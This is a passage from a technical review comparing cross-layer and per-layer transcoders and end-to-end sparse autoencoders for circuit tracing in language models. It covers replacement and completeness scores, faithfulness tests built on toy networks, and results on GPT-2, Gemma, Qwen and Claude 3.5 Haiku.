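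The completeness scores are almost equal, so the CLT's errors take up about the same share of each step as the PLTs' errors. The large difference in replacement must come from somewhere else. If every step avoids errors with a probability equal to the completeness score, then a path of average length survives with a probability of roughly

$$0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60 \quad \text{(CLT)}, \qquad 0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40 \quad \text{(PLTs)}$$

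These are close to the real scores of 0.61 and 0.37. With the CLT's shorter paths, the PLTs would score $0.78^{2.3} \approx 0.56$, so path length could account for most of the difference.

This estimate combines path lengths from one prompt with scores from another, but the exact relation gives the same answer when applied to a single prompt. On the prompt about examiners, the scores imply an average of $0.39 / 0.20 \approx 2.0$ steps for the CLT and $0.63 / 0.22 \approx 2.9$ for the PLTs. These averages are lower than 2.3 and 3.7 partly because they include paths that end early at an error. If the PLTs needed as few steps as the CLT, their replacement score would be about 0.57. Path length therefore explains about 0.20 of the 0.24 difference, and better reconstruction at each step explains the other 0.04.

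PLTs have longer paths because they represent the same thing again at each layer. In the graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLTs produce a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen latents, which the CLT replaces with latents in the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues connect this repetition to the residual stream, which in many networks grows from layer to layer. Normalisation divides by the stream's size, so old information fades unless later layers write it again. A PLT can only write to its own layer, so every repetition needs another latent, whereas a single CLT latent can write all the repetitions.

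Shorter chains are easier to read and less likely to be broken by one missing latent, but they may leave out steps that the network takes. In the PLT graph, latents for Copenhagen activate a latent for Denmark, and the two groups then strengthen each other over several layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this mutual strengthening. If it also happens in the network, the CLT has a better replacement score partly because it misrepresents how the network works. Only experiments that change the network's activity can reveal whether this is the case.

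The comparison also calls for caution because the CLT has far more parameters than the PLTs at the same 10 million latents, so it takes more compute to train. Ameisen and colleagues report that with equal training compute, CLTs did better than PLTs on some metrics and about equally well on others. They consider CLTs worth the extra effort but say that PLTs can also lead to useful findings. They estimate that training a CLT with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU, and that training one with 5 million latents for the 9B model would take more than 3,800 hours.

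### Imitating a vision model

If CLTs gain mainly from shorter paths, they should have less of an advantage on tests that don't involve paths. A study of image models fits this expectation. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs and ordinary transcoders on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP's vision transformer treats each patch of an image as a token and adds one token that summarises the whole image. The researchers replaced the MLPs with each kind of dictionary and measured how often the model still assigned the right label. Both kinds used 128 active latents per token at each layer.

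| Images | Original model | Transcoders in all 12 layers | CLT in all 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65% | 53.89% | 51.12% |
| COCO | 43.12% | 39.54% | 39.12% |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42% | 70.10% | 68.90% |

The CLT did slightly worse on all three sets of images. When the researchers replaced only the last five layers, it did slightly better on all three, and both kinds of dictionary stayed within about half a percentage point of the original accuracy. When they replaced the MLP outputs for the summary token alone, accuracy hardly changed, even across all 12 layers.

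Chatzoudis and colleagues conclude that CLTs and PLTs are very similar as substitutes for the MLPs, and they prefer CLTs because a CLT also splits each layer's output into contributions from earlier layers. They didn't calculate replacement or completeness scores, so their results don't contradict those scores for 18L. But Ameisen and colleagues also found that in 18L the CLT's replacement model matched the network's next token more often than the PLTs' did. The similarity that Chatzoudis and colleagues found suggests that this advantage doesn't carry over to every network.

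### Does a lower error give a better graph?

In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind published a replication. They trained several kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small for 100 million tokens each, then averaged the replacement scores over 260 prompts.

This comparison corrects for the CLTs' extra parameters by giving the PLTs four times as many latents per layer (131,072 versus 32,768). GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so a set of PLTs has 12 encoder and 12 decoder matrices, while a CLT has 12 encoder and 78 decoder matrices. With the larger PLTs, the parameter totals are nearly equal, at a PLT-to-CLT ratio of 96 to 90. The CLTs still had better replacement scores at most levels of sparsity, though the researchers add that the PLTs were not dramatically worse.

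Within each design, lower reconstruction error correlated strongly with higher replacement scores. But the relationship differed between designs: two with the same error could have different replacement scores, and versions with a skip connection had lower scores than those without one.

On GPT-2, skip PLTs had a lower reconstruction error than ordinary PLTs at the same L0, but their replacement scores were generally no better, and often worse, except when very few latents were active. Skip connections had seemed promising for circuits because the linear map in each layer passes on what earlier latents wrote. A latent in a set of skip PLTs therefore writes indirectly to later MLP outputs, much as a CLT latent does, but skip PLTs need far fewer computational resources.

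Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the linear map passes on the errors of earlier layers. In an invented example, an MLP halves its input, turning $(4, 2)$ into $(2, 1)$ on some token. The 4 in the input comes from earlier latents and the 2 from an earlier reconstruction error.

- A skip connection that halves the input reproduces $(2, 1)$ exactly, so the squared error is 0. In the graph, however, the 1 still leads back to the earlier error.
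- An ordinary transcoder with a single active latent might read only the 4 and write $(2, 0)$. Its squared error is 1, and the missing 1 becomes a new error node at this layer.

In both cases, a later latent that reads this output gets 2 from explained sources and 1 from an error. The two transcoders therefore affect the replacement score equally, even though one reconstructs perfectly. Squared error counts everything the linear map gets right, including what it copies from earlier errors, while the replacement score counts only the part that traces back to the input tokens.

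An ordinary latent can also pick up earlier errors, but only those that lie along its encoder vector. A dense linear map can pass on errors in many directions, which may be why the problem is worse for skip connections.

On Llama 3.2 1B, skip transcoders again had lower replacement scores than ordinary ones with the same error. But here their error was so much lower at a given L0 that they did better overall, though still worse than CLTs. A large enough gain in reconstruction can therefore improve the graph. Paulo and Shabalin, who had recommended skip transcoders with Belrose earlier that year, helped write this part of the replication, which concludes that skip PLTs are not a clear improvement on ordinary PLTs for circuit tracing.

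One result doesn't fit this pattern. The replication also tested a type of CLT with fewer parameters, in which all latents that write to a layer share the same decoder vectors. This incremental CLT did about as well as PLTs with the same number of parameters, but with a skip connection it did about as well as a full CLT. Lindsey and colleagues could not yet explain this, or why links between layers help at all. The CLT's extra decoder vectors may capture a linear part of what MLPs do, but then skip connections should help just as much.

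A short round of training on the network's final output brought the replacement model's predictions closer to the network's but slightly lowered the replacement score.

### Evidence from larger cross-layer transcoders

Zhuo and colleagues compared four CLTs on the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B. The CLTs all had 32,768 latents per layer and differed only in how they chose the active ones. The simplest method keeps the 10 strongest latents in each layer. The researchers' own method, Cross-Layer TopK, keeps the 360 strongest across all layers, so difficult layers can have more. Cross-Layer BatchTopK also selects across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU uses learned thresholds. The researchers averaged the graph scores over 100 prompts.

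| Method | L0 over all layers | Reconstruction error | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.04% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| TopK in each layer | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Cross-Layer TopK has both the lowest error and the best graph scores, and Zhuo and colleagues say that its better reconstruction carries over to circuit tracing. The other three rows make this less certain. JumpReLU has by far the highest error but the second-highest replacement score. The researchers attribute the high score to its larger number of active latents, which gives the graph more paths that avoid errors. BatchTopK has a higher error than TopK in each layer, but their replacement scores are nearly the same.

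The sizes of the differences don't match either. Between the two TopK methods with an L0 of 360, error differs by only 0.57 percentage points, but replacement differs by 0.04. Between JumpReLU and TopK in each layer, error differs by 4.5 points and replacement by only 0.012, in the opposite direction. With 100 prompts, a difference of 0.012 may be noise, but even a tie would be surprising if average error determined graph quality.

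Where a CLT places its active latents may matter more than its average error. The middle layers of Qwen3-8B are the hardest to reconstruct, with errors above 40% in layers 15 to 19 when every layer gets 10 active latents. Cross-Layer TopK gives layer 16 an average of 14.4 and the last layer 0.9, which lowers the error in the first 27 layers and raises it in the last nine. JumpReLU and BatchTopK can also move latents between layers, and BatchTopK matches the replacement score of per-layer TopK with 20% fewer active latents. This suggests that errors in the middle of the network do more damage to a graph, though Zhuo and colleagues didn't test this separately.

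Comparing graph scores across networks is even less informative. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released software for training CLTs and reported results for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Their CLTs explain 70% to 80% of the variance, about as much as those for Qwen3-8B, but their replacement scores are around 0.8 and their completeness scores around 0.95. At a completeness of 0.95, a path loses about 5% of its influence to errors at each step, compared with 10% at 0.90. Over four steps, the losses add up to about 0.2 of the total influence at 0.95 and 0.4 at 0.90. Nearly equal completeness scores can therefore go with very different replacement scores.

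Draye and colleagues tried training a CLT to maximise the replacement score directly, since that is the score that matters for circuits, but found the results unstable and noisy. They went back to minimising reconstruction error as a substitute. This is reasonable within a single design, where better reconstruction goes with a higher replacement score. To choose between designs, researchers have to build the graphs and score them.

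### Which latents in the graph need explaining?

Graphs contain far more latents than anyone can read, so researchers prune them, keeping only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues' default settings remove about 90% of the nodes. Pruning also lowers the scores, because the influence of the removed nodes counts as error. For one acronym prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, one with 55 nodes had 0.70 and one with 27 nodes had 0.58. Scores from pruned graphs are comparable only if the graphs are similar in size.

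Pruning also affects how sparse a dictionary should be. Lindsey and colleagues tested different combinations of L0 and pruning and found that the best graphs of a given size came from dictionaries with more active latents than remained after pruning. They recommend an L0 about 5 to 10 times the number of latents per token that should remain. Karvonen and colleagues found that a higher L0 often makes SAE latents harder to explain, so the best L0 for circuits may not be the best for explanation scores.

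Explanation scores for random latents don't suit this purpose either, since a circuit contains only latents that affect the output. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) reverse the usual order by selecting latents before explaining them. They run the network on a normal prompt and a corrupted version of it. For each latent, they multiply the change in its activation by its decoder vectors and by the gradient, which measures how strongly the output depends on small changes where the latent writes. They keep the latents with the largest products.

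The test used cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B on a task where the network must complete a sentence with the right person's name. One hundred selected latents brought the output about as close to the original network's as 4,000 randomly chosen active latents did. Most active latents contribute very little to a given answer, so using a language model to explain them is wasteful.

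Although the selected latents matched 4,000 random ones, they explained only part of the behaviour. With 100 latents, they recovered about 34% of the network's preference for the right name on Llama and 39% on Gemma. With 200, they recovered 43% and 55%.

How strongly a latent activated was a poor guide to its influence. When Chen and colleagues kept the 100 most active latents on Llama, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 1.52, compared with 1.13 for latents selected by influence. Switching off latents one at a time was also a poor guide beyond the first few, because most had no measurable effect when other latents compensated for their absence.

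The selected latents also became harder to explain as the selection grew. One test measured whether a language model could write text that activated a latent, given only its description. On a task about documentation in program code, the average score fell from 0.77 with 50 latents per prompt to 0.62 with 100 for Gemma, and from 0.73 to 0.63 for Llama. The most influential latents may therefore be easier to explain than the rest. If so, averages over random latents underestimate how readable a circuit is. But the evidence for this is weak without the same test on random latents, and for binary transcoders, explanation score was unrelated to importance over most of the range.

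### Are neurons sparse enough already?

All of this assumes that a dictionary gives better graphs than the network's own neurons. Neurons need no training, and a graph that includes all of them has no reconstruction errors. But too many neurons are active at once, and many respond to several unrelated things.

Ameisen and colleagues used neurons as a baseline. They set every neuron below a certain activation to zero, because strongly active neurons are easier to interpret, and counted the removed activations as error. For the graphs, they chose a threshold at which the remaining neurons had about the same explanation scores as the latents of their smallest dictionaries. CLTs and PLTs both did much better than the thresholded neurons on reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability. The researchers still expect that graphs of raw neurons would lead to many interesting findings.

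Arora and others have since argued that circuits are already sparse in neurons. The baseline from 18L doesn't refute this claim, because it selects neurons using a threshold on their activation. Chen and colleagues showed that activation is a poor way to select CLT latents, and the same may be true of neurons. A weakly active neuron can have a large effect if later layers depend on it, but the threshold would remove it.

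A fairer test would select both neurons and latents by their influence on the output, then count how many of each a graph needs to reach the same replacement score. If the counts were similar, the case for training a transcoder would depend on whether its latents are easier to explain than the selected neurons.

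## Does a well-scored circuit show how the network itself works?

A replacement model can reproduce a network's activity at every layer and still compute it in a different way. Reconstruction error and replacement scores can't detect this difference because both are measured while the network runs undisturbed. Researchers have to change something inside both models and compare the effects. Ameisen and colleagues use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how similarly the two respond. In their tests, cross-layer transcoders predicted the effects of a change reasonably well one layer later, but much less well in layers beyond that.

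### The same output by a different route

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem on a small network whose weights the researchers set by hand. The network has four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each +1 or −1. It checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The first MLP layer compares the pairs:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

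The second layer combines the results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

On the input $(1,-1,1,-1)$, $e$ and $g$ are 1 and the other two are 0, so $i = 1$. If only one pair differs, the sum is 1 and $i = 0$.

The researchers trained PLTs and a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 latents per layer. Both reconstructed every output perfectly. The PLT for the second layer learned to read $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the network does. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the CLT used eight latents in the first layer and none in the second. Four of those eight each detected one of the four inputs whose answer is yes, and wrote that answer directly to the second layer's output.

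A simplified version of such a latent has the encoder vector $(1,-1,1,-1)$ and a threshold of 3. The dot product is 4 on the matching input and at most 2 on the others, so the latent activates only on that input. A decoder value of 0.25 then gives $i = 1$.

The reconstruction error is zero for both dictionaries. A graph without errors also has a replacement score of 1, since all influence traces back to the inputs. The CLT even has the shorter path. But suppose a researcher sets $e$ to 0 after the first layer has run:

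| | Network | PLTs | CLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| $i$ on the input $(1,-1,1,-1)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $i$ after setting $e$ to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The CLT's latent takes its input before the change, so it still writes 1. A researcher reading the CLT's graph would expect that $e$ doesn't matter, but the network depends on it.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes an easier check for transcoders. It compares their scores in three settings: replacing all MLPs while giving each transcoder the network's original activations, replacing all MLPs and letting errors carry over from layer to layer, and replacing one MLP at a time. Transcoders that exactly copied the MLPs' computation would score about the same in all three. Failing the check is evidence that they don't copy it exactly. But the CLT above would pass, because it makes no errors that could carry over between layers, so passing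 doesn't prove faithfulness.

### Perturbing a language model and its replacement

Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the research model 18L and in its local replacement model, which agree exactly before any change is made. They kept attention patterns fixed in both. At a single token, they added a latent's encoder vector to the residual stream, added a random direction, or changed a latent in an earlier layer. They consider changing an earlier latent the closest of the three to what happens on ordinary text.

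For each later layer, they subtracted the undisturbed activity from the disturbed activity to get the change $\Delta$ in the network and $\hat\Delta$ in the replacement, then compared the two by cosine similarity and normalised squared error. One layer after the intervention, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the error about 0.4. Their appendix reports cosine similarities of roughly 0.6 to 0.8 for the largest CLT.

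If the error is divided by the squared size of the network's own change, a replacement that predicted no change would have an error of 1. For a cosine of 0.8, the error can't be lower than

$$1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$$

however well the size of the predicted change fits. At one layer's distance, then, most of the error seems to come from the direction of the change rather than its size.

The discrepancies compound over more layers. The predicted direction of a change gets worse gradually, but its predicted size can be far off. A prediction in exactly the right direction but three times too large has an error of $(3-1)^2 = 4$, compared with 1 for predicting no change. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the cause is normalisation, which dampens large changes in the network but stays fixed in the local replacement model.

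Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, although they had better reconstruction, explanation and graph scores. CLTs had much higher replacement scores than PLTs, but they had no similar lead here. Cosine similarities were broadly the same for both, and PLTs had lower error one layer after the intervention, although errors in the largest PLTs built up slightly faster after several layers.

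### Do the edges in a graph predict interventions?

A second test looks more favourable. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each latent in the graph in turn and measured how much the downstream latents changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's influence scores for each pair of latents. A latent's influence on the output also predicted the effect of switching it off better than its activation or its direct edge to the output did.

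Part of this agreement follows from the method. In the invented example with Polish surnames, a latent that writes $(0,0,5)$ contributes 4 to a later latent's input. Removing that vector from the residual stream lowers the input by 4 whatever the network's MLPs do, because the calculation involves only a decoder vector and an encoder vector. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that, with attention fixed, interventions are "nearly forced" to confirm direct edges. If A activates B and B activates C, the informative test is to change A and measure C.

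The test also uses absolute values, so it doesn't check whether one latent activates or suppresses another. The 0.72 therefore supports using influence to decide which latents to look at, but it is weaker evidence that the network follows the paths in the graph.

The interventions in their case studies are coarser still. The researchers usually change a whole group of related latents together, often setting them to the negative of their original activations. They try several ranges of layers and choose the one with the largest effect. Such experiments can confirm that "Digital" matters for the acronym "DAG", but they test few of a graph's detailed predictions.

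### How a cross-layer transcoder shortens Copenhagen

The PLT and CLT graphs for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" lead to different predictions about what happens if a researcher removes the Denmark signal halfway through the network. In the PLT graph, Copenhagen and Denmark latents strengthen each other, so if the network works this way, later layers should write less about Copenhagen after the removal. In the CLT graph, Copenhagen latents appear only in the first layer, which has already fixed what they write to every later layer, so the same intervention leaves their output unchanged.

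Merging repetitions of one concept in a single latent seems less harmful than merging different concepts. If two layers both write Copenhagen, one latent can summarise them fairly well. But if one layer derives Denmark from Copenhagen and the next uses Denmark to get a language or a currency, a latent that maps Copenhagen directly to the answer leaves out the step a researcher most wants to see.

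### Why the sparsity penalty favours skipped steps

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* attributes the problem to how little an extra decoder vector adds to the sparsity penalty. A CLT needs another active latent to represent an intermediate step, which increases the penalty, but it can skip the step by having an already active latent write to one more layer.

The tanh penalty of Ameisen and colleagues uses the joint length of a latent's decoder vectors, so two vectors of length 1 count as $\sqrt{2}$, not 2. With the activation and the constant $c$ also set to 1, the costs are:

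| Solution | Penalty, in units of $\lambda$ |
|---|---|
| One latent that writes to one layer | $\tanh(1) \approx 0.76$ |
| One latent that writes to two layers | $\tanh(\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.89$ |
| Two latents that write to one layer each | $2\tanh(1) \approx 1.52$ |

Writing to a second layer adds a penalty of 0.13, about a sixth of what a second latent adds. In a CLT with TopK, decoder vectors add no penalty.

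A shallow solution usually needs many more latents in total, because it has to cover each combination of inputs separately. This could push a CLT towards the network's real steps. But the penalty applies only to active latents, so a large table of rarely active ones adds little to it, as long as the dictionary has room for them. The hand-built network has just 16 possible inputs, which makes such a table unusually easy to learn.

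The researchers looked for the same tendency in GPT-2 small. They trained a CLT and PLTs with about 10,000 latents per layer and an average of 12 to 15 active in each. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while the PLTs had similar numbers throughout. On Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the direct contributions to the output in CLT graphs came from the first two layers, while those in PLT graphs were spread fairly evenly over the network.

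These patterns fit the argument, but they would also appear if the CLT only merged repetitions of the same concept. For example, a legitimate Copenhagen latent also starts early and writes to many layers. The evidence shows that CLTs move work to early layers, but it doesn't show that this work includes separate steps.

### A software licence with two explanations

For example, Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT licence, a standard software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the network predicts "sell". The PLT graph contains latents that promote forms of "sell" and others that are active on lists of present-tense verbs. This suggests that general grammar accounts for much of the prediction and memorisation adds a correction. In the CLT graph, the "sell" latents connect mainly to the first two layers, which suggests that the network just looks up the memorised text.

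The researchers wrote 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without them. The PLTs' verb latents were active at the expected place in 11 of the prompts with lists and in none of those without. Suppressing these latents changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence that the network can't have memorised. The researchers found no corresponding latents in the CLT.

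This makes it likely that the network represents something about verb form, but it doesn't settle which graph is right. The CLT may have missed one concept, as any dictionary can. The researchers reply that the CLT's training objective makes this kind of miss more likely, and they concede that the intermediate step in the PLTs' graph might not exist in the network. The two dictionaries also came from different teams, so cross-layer decoders aren't the only difference between them.

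Another objection concerns the hand-built network. One layer is enough to compute the function, so perhaps it doesn't matter that the CLT uses one step. The researchers answer that the purpose of a CLT is to show how the network solved the task, and the network used two. A sceptic might still care only about wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. That is easy to check for the simplified latent above. On $(1,-1,1,-0.2)$, the network gives

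$$e = 1,\quad g = 0.2,\quad i = 1 + 0.2 - 1 = 0.2$$

The latent's dot product is 3.2, still above the threshold, so it writes $0.25 \times 3.2 = 0.8$. The different computation leads to a wrong prediction here, but two models could agree on every input and still work differently.

As a possible remedy, the researchers suggest adding up the lengths of the decoder vectors separately, so that writing to two layers counts twice. Someone who had tried this on CLTs for Qwen 3 reported little change in how active latents were spread over the layers. The tanh function may be the reason, because it limits the increase in the penalty for writing to two layers. The penalty rises from 0.89 to only $\tanh(2) \approx 0.96$, still far below the 1.52 for two latents. Limiting each latent to a few neighbouring layers would prevent the longest jumps and reduce the compute needed for training, but the researchers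 hadn't tested it.

### Ordinary transcoders can memorise, too

PLTs have less freedom to diverge from the network, because each has to produce the right output from the activity just before its own layer. Chris Olah of Anthropic compares this to two sorting algorithms that must have the same memory contents after every step, which probably forces them to be the same algorithm. But *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) constructs a case where a single-layer transcoder is unfaithful.

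The network in his example computes the absolute value of each input coordinate with two neurons:

$$y_j = \text{ReLU}(x_j) + \text{ReLU}(-x_j)$$

Each input coordinate is usually zero and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such data learns almost exactly the right latents. Olah then made one input, $p = (1,1,1,0,0,\ldots)$, appear repeatedly in the training data. With 5% repetition, the transcoder learned an extra latent that detects $p$ and writes $p$, although the network itself processes $p$ like any other input. The transcoder also adjusted the latents for the first three coordinates so that they stay off on $p$.

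The extra latent saves activity, because $p$ needs one active latent instead of three. More repetition and stronger pressure for sparsity both made it more likely to form. Take a version with output $p \cdot \text{ReLU}(p \cdot x - 2)$. On $p$, the dot product is 3 and the output is exactly right. If the first coordinate drops to 0.9, the network's first three outputs are $(0.9, 1, 1)$, but the latent writes $(0.9, 0.9, 0.9)$. The Jacobian, which describes how small changes in the input affect the output, shows the mistake:

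$$J_{\text{network}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Olah added a penalty for the difference between the two Jacobians, estimated with little compute by testing random directions. This removed the extra latent, though some of the others remained slightly off. He presents the work as preliminary, with low confidence in all its claims, and notes that a transcoder could get around the penalty with latents that have large weights but are barely active. He also doesn't expect a good transcoder to match the Jacobian perfectly. If a network spreads a concept over ten neurons that also represent other things, the Jacobian contains traces of them, which a clean dictionary should leave out.

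This qualification matters for Shabalin and Piotrowski's results on real transcoders. On Gemma 3 4B, they found that latents that closely copy single neurons account for most of the agreement with the MLP's Jacobian. They also compared a transcoder of about 32,000 latents with a second one trained from a different random start. About 7,600 of the first transcoder's 8,100 neuron-like latents had a close match in the second, compared with about 2,200 of its remaining 24,000 or so.

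Neuron-like latents have an advantage on the first test, since the MLP's Jacobian is a sum over neurons. Low agreement for the other latents could mean that they are unfaithful or that they represent concepts spread over many neurons. Their instability between training runs is stronger evidence that they are unfaithful, because a mechanism in the network doesn't depend on how someone trains the transcoder.

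The same study also shows that the replacement score depends little on whether a graph uses the network's own parts. Graphs built from an MLP's most active neurons scored lower than graphs from the Gemma Scope transcoders at 10 to 100 active units per token, though not lower than graphs from TopK transcoders. The Gemma Scope graphs scored higher even though the network computes with neurons, and a transcoder latent may be something that the transcoder's training added.

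### Addition with and without geometry

A dictionary can also lose the arrangement of concepts relative to one another. Using addition as an example, Lindsey and colleagues report that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures because they are trained to preserve information but not geometry.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence that language models place numbers on a shape like a helix, with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, and add by combining angles. On the circle for last digits, each step is 36 degrees. To add 36 and 59, a network could add the angles for 6 and 9:

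$$6 \times 36^\circ + 9 \times 36^\circ = 540^\circ, \qquad 540^\circ - 360^\circ = 180^\circ = 5 \times 36^\circ$$

The last digit is 5. The same rule works for every pair of digits.

The CLT for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku represents 36 + 59 differently. One latent is active when the numbers end in 6 and 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. Other latents estimate the size of the sum, and the two paths together produce 95. A different pair of digits needs a different latent, as in an addition table, and the list of latents doesn't show that the digits lie on a circle.

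The table isn't purely an artefact of the dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a latent's input, before the threshold, is the sum of one contribution from each number being added. If a latent for "the sum is 5" is active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No latent can detect a sum without an intermediate step, and ordinary neurons have a similar limit.

Interventions on Haiku also partly supported the table. Suppressing the latents for a last digit of 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the network had added 9 to itself while keeping the tens digit. But suppressing the latents for 9 gave 91, while the same reasoning predicts 92. The graph identifies separate paths for the answer's last digit and its size, but it doesn't show the general rule that may lie behind the last-digit path.

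Whether this is unfaithful depends on what the network does with the circle. Olah distinguishes a wrong mechanism from a right one described in a needlessly complicated way, and he puts replacing a continuous shape with many separate latents in the second group. If the table responds to interventions as the network does, it makes more work for researchers but doesn't mislead them about the prompt. A graph for one sum still describes only that sum, and researchers would need many related prompts to recover a rule for all of them.

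Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* found a similar pattern in a task with a partly known solution. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 11. Hanna and others had already identified neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones across a wide range of starting years. Some of the CLT's latents were much narrower. One contributed only for starting years from 06 to 14, and another only for 11. A third promoted even numbers after odd starting years, which doesn't help with the task.

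The researchers chose these latents from the graph for 1711 alone, which favours latents specific to that year. They suggest that combining many prompts might reveal a cleaner circuit, closer to the one Hanna and others found in the neurons.

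## What changes when a dictionary is trained on the network's final output?

Squared error ignores how much later layers use each direction, so end-to-end training instead optimizes the dictionary to preserve the network's predictions when it is inserted. This roughly halves the number of active latents an SAE needs for a given loss increase. But a dictionary can also reproduce those predictions through computations the network doesn't use, and in a test on GPT-2, closer predictions did not lead to better attribution graphs.

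### A loss on the predictions

The usual measure of how far two sets of predictions differ is the KL divergence. Let $y_i$ be the probability that the original network gives to token $i$, and $\hat{y}_i$ the probability it gives with the dictionary's output patched in:

$$\text{KL} = \sum_i y_i \ln\frac{y_i}{\hat{y}_i}$$

It is zero only if all the probabilities match. If the network gives 0.8 and 0.2 to two tokens and the patched network gives 0.6 and 0.4, the KL divergence is

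$$0.8\,\ln\frac{0.8}{0.6} + 0.2\,\ln\frac{0.2}{0.4} \approx 0.09$$

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on two losses built from it. For an SAE at layer $l$ of a network with $L$ layers, with latent activations $f$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \text{KL} + \phi\,\lVert f\rVert_1$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \text{KL} + \phi\,\lVert f\rVert_1 + \frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\lVert \hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)}\rVert^2$$

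Here $a^{(k)}$ is the original activity at layer $k$, and $\hat{a}^{(k)}$ is the activity at that layer with the SAE in place. The constants $\phi$ and $\beta$ scale the terms. The network's weights stay fixed. The second loss, which Braun and colleagues call end-to-end plus downstream, also penalizes differences from the original activity in all later layers. Neither loss includes the squared error at the SAE's own layer, which is the only error an ordinary "local" SAE is trained to reduce.

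### Errors that cost nothing

Suppose the activation vector is $(3, 4)$ and later layers use only the first number. The reconstruction $(3, 0)$ has a squared error of 16, but it leaves the network's output unchanged, so the KL divergence is zero. A local SAE needs a latent to reconstruct the second number. In an end-to-end SAE, that latent would only add to the sparsity penalty, so training tends to remove it.

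Braun and colleagues found a direction of this kind before layer 10 of GPT-2 small. Activations vary most along this direction, mainly because of huge values at the first token. At all other tokens, the downstream SAE reproduced it badly, with a correlation of 0.262 between original and reconstruction. Replacing this part of the activations with values from other text, again leaving out the first token, gave a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any of the other 29 directions they tested. The local SAE reproduced the direction well, but it had a cluster of 593 latents pointing partly away from it, compared with 2 in the downstream SAE.

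The evidence for MLPs is similar. Shabalin and Piotrowski's sparsified neurons, with a linear correction, had lower KL divergence than transcoders but much higher reconstruction error. The researchers conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the network's behaviour. But only the correction was trained on KL divergence, so the comparison favours the neurons.

The reconstruction's size also matters little, because normalisation divides the residual stream by its size before each layer reads it. At layer 10, excluding the first token, the pure end-to-end SAE's outputs were on average 15% as long as the original activations, compared with 91% for the local SAE. A smaller reconstruction can still change the stream's direction after the next layer adds its output. Suppose the stream is $(6, 8)$ and the SAE outputs $(3, 4)$, which has the same direction. If the next layer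 adds $(0, 5)$ to each, the results are $(6, 13)$ and $(3, 9)$, which have different directions.

A more serious problem is that many different activations can produce the same output. A network might work out "France" in layer 7 and use it in layer 9 to predict "Paris". An SAE at layer 6 could instead write a vector that promotes "Paris" directly, which the residual stream would carry to the output. The prediction would be right, but a researcher reading the latents would miss the intermediate "France" step. Braun and colleagues added the downstream term to make such shortcuts less likely, since a "Paris" vector in layers 7 and 8 would count as an error.

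### Half the active latents for the same loss

They trained SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small before layers 2, 6 and 10, with 46,080 latents each and about 410 million tokens of text. A few runs on a one-million-parameter model of children's stories gave similar results. The table compares SAEs with similar loss increases, which stand in brackets after each L0:

| Layer | Local SAE | End-to-end | End-to-end plus downstream |
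|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.5 (0.016) | 33.4 (0.020) | 36.2 (0.015) |
| 6 | 69.4 (0.144) | 27.5 (0.145) | 36.8 (0.124) |
| 10 | 162.7 (0.122) | 62.3 (0.131) | 70.2 (0.144) |

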